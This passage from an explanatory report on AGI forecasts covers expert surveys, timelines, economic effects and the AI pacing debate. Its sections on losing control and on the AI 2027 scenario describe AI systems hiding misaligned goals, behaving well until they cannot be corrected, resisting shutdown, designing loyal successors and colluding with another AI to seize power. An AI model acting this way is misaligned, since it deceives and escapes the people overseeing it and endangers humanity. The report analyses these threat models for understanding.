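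Three months later, the surprise came from the other direction. Allowing for a wrong model should therefore widen a forecast on both sides instead of only delaying it. If Kokotajlo had assigned a 20% chance to the model being badly wrong, and a 20% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up in that case, he would have put the overall chance of that speed-up at about 7% instead of 4%. He would still have been surprised in November, but he would have had less reason to change his timeline so much at once.

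## What forecasters expect AGI to do to humanity

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether humanity will survive it. Some expect human extinction or mass unemployment, others expect cures for most diseases, and others expect a slow change like electrification. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what happens if AI keeps designing better AI. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on arguments about how each outcome would happen.

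### Losing control of AI

The argument that AI could kill everyone begins with how companies train it. Developers can't write a goal into a model directly, so they reward behaviour they like, and the model may learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training. A capable AI with almost any long-term goal would benefit from more money and computing power, and from stopping people who want to switch it off. If it understands that people would correct its goal, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. People might then die because the AI treats them as a threat, or because it takes the land and energy they need.

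Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the problem more mathematically. If an AI maximises something that depends on only a few of the variables it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values for even a tiny gain in what it maximises. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be terrible. The first round of ESPAI, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), showed respondents this argument, and 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem.

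Some specialists put the danger very high. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

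Critics mostly dispute that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would secretly pursue it for years. Language models learn largely from human writing and may end up with a loose set of habits and no long-range goal. Companies also release new models every few months, so they should have many chances to find a bad goal while the AI is still too weak to do much about it. These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain. They are less reassuring about an AI that hides its goal well, because it would look the same in tests as an AI with no hidden goal.

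Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains instead that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. That may well be true, but it doesn't make extinction any more or less likely.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* turns the argument about hidden goals into a story with two endings. In autumn 2027, researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with China only months behind.

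In the first ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 is so useful to the government and the armed forces that they give it more and more authority. It then makes a secret deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and the two countries adopt a jointly designed successor that they believe will keep the peace. In 2030, once robots can run the economy without people, this AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

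In the second ending, the committee cuts Agent-4 off and returns to an older model. Outside researchers join the company and help it build AI that reasons in readable English, which makes deception easier to catch. The US pools its companies' computing power to stay ahead of China. Within about a year the committee has a superintelligence that obeys it, and people survive and become very rich. But a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this course either.

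A story with this many specific steps is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. A single vote separates its two endings, but they aren't a forecast of 50/50 odds. They are more useful for locating disagreements. Someone who finds the first ending absurd may think that Agent-4 would never have acquired a stable goal of its own, that its developers would have noticed sooner, or that it couldn't have gained control of so much physical equipment. A weak point of the second ending is that the researchers solve within months a problem that has resisted years of work.

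Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, have since proposed a third course, which is to delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. This would also address the main problem with the second ending.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever disobeyed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, leaders lose much of their reason to care what people want. This already happens in some oil-rich states, where the government is funded by oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' consent.

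This can happen without any single AI seizing anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that self-improvement can involve a whole system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. A company's staff might approve every change to its AI while understanding almost none of them, and whether they have lost control depends partly on how control is defined.

The best objection is that obedient AI would help people resist. Voters who noticed their influence shrinking could ask their AI advisers what was happening and how to stop it, and a slow process would give them decades to act. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition makes resistance hard, because a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, even if everyone would prefer a world where all companies kept them. Societies have sometimes solved problems of this kind, as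 with child labour, and sometimes failed. A gradual loss of human influence seems possible, but its probability is very hard to estimate.

### Power in a few hands

The same loss of dependence could benefit a small group. Would-be dictators have always needed thousands of others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person, or a company's leaders could build hidden loyalties into models that the army later buys.

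This becomes much harder if several rivals have equally good AI. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts, 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. CFR suggests that the first group expects AI to keep improving mainly through expensive scaling, while the second expects new methods to make it cheap. If so, forecasts about dictatorship, like forecasts of when AGI will arrive, depend on whether there will be breakthroughs.

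Even the second group's forecast is only partly comforting. Dozens of states might be able to develop frontier AI in 2035 while one country owns most of the chips needed to run it. Cheap, widespread AI would also make it easier for terrorists or criminals to cause a catastrophe.

### Growth and jobs

Economic forecasts differ more than almost any others. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers. AI could affect about 20% of work by value, companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that, and doing so would save about 14% of the cost:

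$$0.20\times 0.23\times 0.144\approx 0.0066$$

That is a gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. Tom Davidson examined in 2021 whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow by 30% *a year*, about ten times the recent rate. At that rate the economy would double every two years and eight months.

These forecasts assume very different amounts of automation. Acemoglu based his on the language models of the time. The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes. To estimate the effect of larger ones, suppose AI does a share $f$ of all work at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining work. If every product still requires the same mixture of tasks, output rises to $1/(1-f)$ times its old level.

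| Share of work AI does | Total rise in output | Extra growth per year if it takes 10 years | Extra growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

Output is ten times higher at 99% automation than at 90%, which is why economists who expect people to keep doing some of the work forecast moderate growth. The table also overstates AI's effect, because it leaves out the time people would need to retrain and companies would need to build chips, robots and power stations.

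In ESPAI's first round in 2016, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Only 29% thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was probably right.

Dario Amodei made the most prominent forecast of mass unemployment in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2025 jobs report expected far milder effects. Their answers implied that 92 million jobs would be lost worldwide by 2030 and 170 million created, from all causes, not only AI. LEAP's median expert also expected a modest change, with generative AI assisting in 18% of American work hours in 2030.

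The usual objection to forecasts of mass unemployment is that people have always found new work after earlier waves of automation. When machines make part of a job cheaper, customers often buy more of the product, and the work that still requires a person becomes more valuable. In the table, the remaining human work is worth more at 99% automation than at 50%. But this reasoning fails at 100%, because people have no other work to move to. In a 2024 economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can keep rising if there is always some harder task that AI can't yet do, but they collapse if there isn't. Experience with looms and tractors can't settle which case applies to AGI, because those machines never came close to doing all human work.

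### Health and science

Amodei also made some of the most hopeful forecasts, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years. That would include preventing nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by at least 95% and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He reasons that a small number of very able researchers make most of the important discoveries in biology, and AI could supply millions of such researchers.

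AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* rates how far the world has moved towards each of the 18 predictions in Amodei's essay. In late November 2026 the average score was 18 out of 100, with 20 for cancer, 10 for lifespan and 5 for economic growth. The scores are one website's opinion, and they don't test the forecast, because his five-to-ten-year period starts only when powerful AI exists.

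His critics point out that thinking is often a small part of medical research. If a drug takes ten years to develop and seven of those are spent on trials in patients, doing all the other work instantly saves only three years. AI might still choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, and companies could test many more at once. Inventing a medicine also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Measles vaccines have existed since the 1960s, yet by November 2026 the US, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles-elimination status, even as worldwide deaths from the disease reached a record low. Great gains in health seem very likely if AGI arrives and people keep control of it, but "100 years of progress" may reach patients considerably later than it reaches laboratories.

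### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect none of these dramatic outcomes soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and which people controlled throughout. They argue that each step between a better model and a changed society can go only so fast, and that the steps are slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI.

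They also doubt that intelligence gives an AI much power by itself. An AI that plans brilliantly still has to act through bank accounts, computer networks and institutions that people can defend. They therefore recommend strengthening ordinary defences, such as cybersecurity, over trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

So far the economic data mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, although AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. AI research is the hardest case for their view, because an AI company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training, without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace suggests that this is already happening to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a brilliant AI inside a laboratory still has no power outside it. They disagree with people like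 Irving largely about how quickly an AI could turn its intelligence into power outside the laboratory.

### What AI researchers expect

ESPAI asks researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. AI Impacts' newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are from December 2024, but people usually quote figures from the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues describe.

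| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Median in 2016 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each comes from a different respondent. Over seven years of major AI advances, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the median for an extremely good one halved.

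In 2023, 68.3% of researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

The survey also asked about extinction more directly, in three versions that went to different people.

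| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome's median is twice as high as the first's, even though it is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Describing how a catastrophe might happen probably made it easier to imagine. AI Impacts notes that the median was 5% in three of its four wordings. This consistency is reassuring, but people may also choose a round number like 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

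Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised headlines about the survey, which typically said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Part of that criticism is clearly right, because the survey's terms "extremely bad" and "severe disempowerment" both include outcomes where people survive.

Another survey is compatible with ESPAI, though the two seem at first to disagree. University College London invited more than 4,000 AI researchers to answer questions about AI and society. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks and only 9% saw more risks. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they mostly aren't. But the survey asked for their single biggest worry, and someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misinformation instead, because it is already here.

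### What the tournament found

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They spent months comparing arguments, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. The table shows their final median forecasts.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject | Ratio |
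|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, which the Forecasting Research Institute emphasises, but the experts' estimates were higher by about the same ratio for nuclear war as for AI. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile humanity is in general, and superforecasters' lack of specialist knowledge about AI may matter less than it seems to.

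The experts weren't typical specialists either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists have long worried about human extinction.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This suggests that the disagreement is very deep, though the format also made persuasion harder. One participant recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

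In the institute's later project with 22 people, the two camps had more time together but still barely converged on the risk by 2100. The sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but they expected the danger to come much later. Over the next thousand years, they gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other terrible outcome from AI, close to the worried group's 40%.

### What the LEAP panel expects

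In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's importance in 2040 would match that of electricity (level 8 on LEAP's scale), a 24% chance that it would match that of agriculture (level 9) and an 11% chance that it would match that of the rise of humans (level 10). Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, while the public expected less. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

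The scale measures how important AI's effects are, not whether they are good, so level 10 could mean the end of disease or of humanity. Superforecasters gave extinction from AI a very low probability in 2022, but they now agree closely with the experts about how much AI will matter.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive.

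| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US is positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

These percentages are shares of people, so 57.5% doesn't mean a 57.5% chance of a good result. An expert who thinks AI will probably help but might kill everyone would count as positive. The 20-year period ends in 2046, and the median expert's answers imply that AGI probably won't have arrived by then. Most of this optimism is therefore about AI that falls short of AGI, and is weak evidence of what the same experts expect afterwards.

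### Researchers who want to slow down

Researchers' views on what to do about AI have probably shifted more than their stated probabilities. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, about 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, Sandle reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

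The two questions differ, so the apparently large change may not be real, though the events of 2026 could easily explain one. "Slowing or stopping" covers both people who would like a few months' delay and people who want a permanent ban. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey on the subject. And someone can favour slowing down while thinking catastrophe unlikely, because even a 5% chance of extinction might justify a delay of several years.

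### Why these probabilities are hard to check

Forecasts of human extinction from AGI may never be usefully scored, unlike forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which eventually will be. Forecasters also lack a good base rate for extinction. None of the thousands of technologies people have invented has wiped out humanity, which suggests the risk is very low. But every other human species that once lived alongside ours is extinct, which suggests the risk is high, though scientists still argue about why they died out. Anyone who counts past disasters also has to allow for survivorship bias, because only a surviving species can do the counting.

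People also use the same word for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of "doom" that range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, some wider catastrophe or a permanent loss of human power. It lists Paul Christiano at 46%, which in his 2023 post was the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people die in that period at 20%, and the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. His 46% and the XPT's 3% therefore refer to different events.

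Small probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI this century is either 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, or 3%. If we could observe separate copies of humanity, about 112 would all have to survive before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. We can observe only one, and if people are still here in 2100, the odds in favour of the lower figure will rise by a factor of only 1.03.

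Most people also have little feeling for small probabilities. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for the probability of extinction as "1 in X", the answers were about a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters much less, since many had considered the question before. That seems likely, but even a thousandfold drop would turn an estimate of 3% into one in 33,000.

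Scoring rules also fail for forecasts of extinction. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability $p$ loses $p^2$ if humanity survives and $(1-p)^2$ if it doesn't. Nobody would be alive to receive the second penalty, so the only score a forecaster can receive is $p^2$, which is lowest at $p=0$. A forecaster who cares about their record should therefore say zero, whatever they believe. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about lesser catastrophes that would leave survivors to score the forecasts. The XPT, for example, included a question on the death of a tenth of humanity.

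The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions and their views on the risks by 2100, so we can't yet use track records to decide whether to trust the worried or the unworried. Some well-regarded forecasting groups, such as Samotsvety, give higher risks from AI than the typical superforecaster, but they are too few to settle the question.

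## How the speed of arrival bears on outcomes and plans

A forecaster with a timeline and a view of AGI's dangers can combine the two. The overall chance of a bad outcome is the chance of each arrival date times the chance of a bad outcome given that date, added up over all the dates:

$$P(\text{bad})=\sum_t P(\text{arrival at }t)\times P(\text{bad}\mid\text{arrival at }t)$$

Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving early, with a 20% chance of a bad outcome, and a 60% chance of arriving later, with an 8% chance. (All these figures are illustrative.) The overall chance is

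$$0.4\times 0.20+0.6\times 0.08=12.8\%$$

| Change | Overall chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| Ten points of probability move from early to later arrival | 11.6% |
| The same ten points move, but the risk in those cases falls only to 14% | 12.2% |
| Preparation halves the risk of an early arrival | 8.8% |

The second row could describe news that AGI is harder to build than people thought. That news is reassuring partly because AI that is hard to build will probably also improve slowly once it exists. A law that delays AGI doesn't make it harder to build, so the third row may better describe the law's effect. The risk falls most in the last row, where the date doesn't change, though halving the risk may be much harder than arranging a delay.

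### Is an early arrival more dangerous?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It puts the risk of an AI takeover highest in the 2027 world, because alignment researchers would have had the least time and few governments would have much experience with AI or any binding agreement about it. Developers also hope to monitor stronger models with weaker ones they trust, which works less well if each new model is far ahead of the last.

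But a later AGI could be more dangerous if it comes late because it needs a different method. Today's models learn from human writing and so pick up a good understanding of human values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games, for example, would probably be harder to align.

AI takeover is only one of the dangers. Researchers at Forethought estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. One based their estimate on the chance that the US or China gains a decisive lead.

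| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gains a decisive lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| China gains a decisive lead | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of extreme concentration of power if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Implied overall chance of extreme concentration of power | 24% | 21% | 27% |

The overall chance hardly changes (the author's own totals are 24%, 20% and 25%), but most of the danger comes from inside the US if AGI arrives early and from China if it arrives late.

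After adding other risks, both authors concluded that a future without AI takeover would be most valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035. They admit that they could easily have favoured 2027 if they had made the estimates on a different day. The figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular date, but they show why someone can fear an early arrival without thinking that later is always better.

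### A later date and a faster takeoff

The date AGI arrives is separate from the speed of takeoff. AGI could arrive in 2028 and improve slowly for a decade, or arrive in 2045 and far surpass human abilities within months.

Forethought expects early arrival and fast takeoff to go together. If each improvement is difficult, AGI takes longer both to arrive and to surpass people. Companies will also probably automate software research, where progress can be quick, before they automate the slow work of building chip factories, so an early takeoff would depend mostly on software.

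A deliberate pause could reverse this pattern, because companies may keep installing chips while they wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Suppose a lab stops improving its models for a year at the start of takeoff, then resumes with its usual share of chips. It then has four times as much computing power and does research twice as fast. By Gan's equations, takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the one-year pause delays its end by only about five months.

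The lab can avoid this by resuming with fewer chips. After a year, an eighth of its computing power can do the research that half of it would have done before. Takeoff then lasts the full 18 months, and the lab can use many of the spare chips for safety research. The rules for restarting therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

They matter even more between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same kind of model to international agreements. If computing power kept doubling every six months, a country that broke an agreement after two years would have 16 times as much as when it signed. In practice it might have less, since investors may not pay for as many chips during a pause.

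Extra time can add danger as well as reduce it. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a more powerful one. Slowing down adds months of running the model without changing the total danger from the steps, so it helps only if safety research reduces the danger by more than the extra months add.

Gan's main scenario uses an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. A lab can lower this to 8% by first doing only safety research for a period, then repeating the full-speed path while putting its spare chips into safety. Its customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If that research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan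 can both keep the risk to roughly 1% a month and finish within a year of the full-speed date.

### What people lose by waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it now rather than never then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

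$$1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

If superintelligence would extend their remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Few people propose never building AGI, so Bostrom's results on how long to wait are more useful. The best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is short when safety research advances very quickly, because the work is soon done, and when it advances very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

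In this model, people die at a steady rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay therefore benefits people alive today only if it cuts that risk to about 18%. That requirement seems too strict for a short delay, because 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, cutting the risk to 19.4% would be enough.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

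### Plans for a wide range of dates

People with wide timelines can't put off planning until the date is clear, because that may not happen until AGI is almost here. They also shouldn't plan only for the median, because AGI could arrive years before it or decades after. Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, tests of AI systems, international forums | Now, whatever the timeline |
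| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously, since stopping and restarting is costly |
| Protection against dangerous abilities | When a model first shows the ability, even before its release |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When the effects appear in economic data |
| Strict safety rules that make sense only if AGI is near | While that assumption holds, with regular reviews |

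The fourth row leaves less time to prepare than it seems to. Governments may need years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and set up retraining, so they have to build those systems before a problem appears in the data. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, there might also be few new jobs to retrain for.

Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that would require planners to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If the length of tasks AI can finish keeps doubling at its recent pace from the level reported for GPT-6 Astra, the first sign could appear in early 2027, though a strict standard of reliability could easily add a year.

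They also warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and many other tests that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy much. A government would probably do better to start a review within a month of seeing a sign than to commit in advance to a response it may no longer want.

### Preparing too early or too late

The usual argument for preparing now is that being too late costs far more than being too early. If preparation costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ when AGI arrives early, which has probability $p$, it is worthwhile when

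$$pL>C$$

When there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives early, preparing for it is worth the cost if doing so would prevent a loss more than ten times as large. Much of this preparation, such as developing the ability to test AI models, would also be useful if AGI arrived in 2050.

But a large enough $L$ can justify almost any expense. Sarma and colleagues point out that acting too early does real harm that is hard to see. Rules that a large company can afford may ruin a start-up, restrictions on open models may leave power with a few laboratories, and nobody can count the research that early action prevents.

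False alarms can also make officials trust later warnings less. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2028, and campaigners announce that it definitely will. If they are right, the announcement raises the chance that governments are ready from 30% to 50%. If they are wrong, the loss of trust lowers the chance that governments are ready when AGI does arrive from 60% to 50%. Overall, the campaign lowers the chance that governments are ready from 54% to 50%. Campaigners could avoid much of this damage by stating the 20% chance, because they would then have said that AGI probably wouldn't arrive by 2028.

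### Where effort counts most

Some people who work on AI risk plan mainly for short timelines even if they think long ones are more likely. They argue that fewer people are prepared for an early AGI and that the risk is higher, so each person's work can achieve more. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the right comparison has three parts:

$$\text{benefit}=P(\text{date})\times\text{reduction in takeover risk}\times\text{value of the future without takeover}$$

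Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research will be fully automated around 2027 and a 40% chance that it will happen around 2035, and could reduce the risk of takeover 1.5 times as much in the earlier case. According to one Forethought author's figures, a future without takeover is 1.29 times as valuable in the 2035 case. The relative expected benefit is then $0.2\times1.5=0.30$ for planning for 2027 and $0.4\times1.29=0.52$ for planning for 2035, so the researcher should plan for 2035. If the probabilities were 40% and 30%, the benefits would be 0.60 and 0.39, and the researcher should plan for 2027.

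Which arrival dates to plan for also depends on what someone has to offer. An experienced researcher can start today, but a funder may struggle to spend billions usefully before the end of 2027. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers focus on early dates and funders on dates nearer 2035. It suggests that people trying to improve the world after a safe transition consider even later dates.

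Some projects lose surprisingly little value when timelines are uncertain. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before a five-year project is finished, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value, which may still be more than the best alternative offers. Someone who expects automated AI researchers in 2027 has much more reason to hesitate before starting a doctorate.

### Forecasts that change the date

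A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. Moore's Law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip and became the semiconductor industry's shared plan. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Confident forecasts of AGI can be self-fulfilling in the same way, by attracting money for chips and researchers.

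The effect can also reverse. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The following month, a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. AI shares had already been falling for weeks because investors doubted the revenue, as MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) point out in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, although President Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory for the crash. If companies now build fewer data centres, timelines that assume computing power will keep growing at its old rate will be too early.

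An alarming forecast may instead prompt restraint, and it becomes less likely to come true as more people heed it. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and used the forecast to call for an industry-wide pause.

Suppose that without any reaction, the milestone would have a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and that every ten points in the published forecast prompts enough restraint to lower the real chance by five. Publishing 60% would then reduce the real chance to 30%. The only forecast that matches its own effect is 40%, since

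$$60\%-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 40\%=40\%$$

Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one does follow, nobody will be able to check whether they were right.

### The pacing debate

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He gave better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" because leading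 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay looks much less substantial in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that moving the start of training from November to January postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model it starts training in January can presumably use better methods than one started in November.

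A waiting period would have more effect because it applies to each new model. Amodei proposes a law under which companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which he considers very uncertain.

| Waiting period throughout takeoff | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
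|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the second row, the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which are generous assumptions. A rule that covered only much stronger models would probably achieve less.

The calculation at the start of this section gives a rough estimate of how much these delays would lower the risk. If the risk fell steadily from 20% to 8% over five years, a three-day delay would lower it by about 0.02 percentage points, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lower it by 0.7 to 1 point. But Anthropic's six weeks could also lower the risk without changing the date. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If the company uses the time to make theft much harder, that could easily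 lower the risk more than the three-day delay would.

A slowdown might also suit the companies financially, since they must pay for each new round of research while building enough data centres to serve their customers. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) found no public evidence that this motivated the September appeals.

The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

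In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts careful work will be enough but doesn't really argue for it. Anthropic hopes to set an example that other companies follow, but Mowshowitz thinks that by staying near the front it also encourages them to race. He agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

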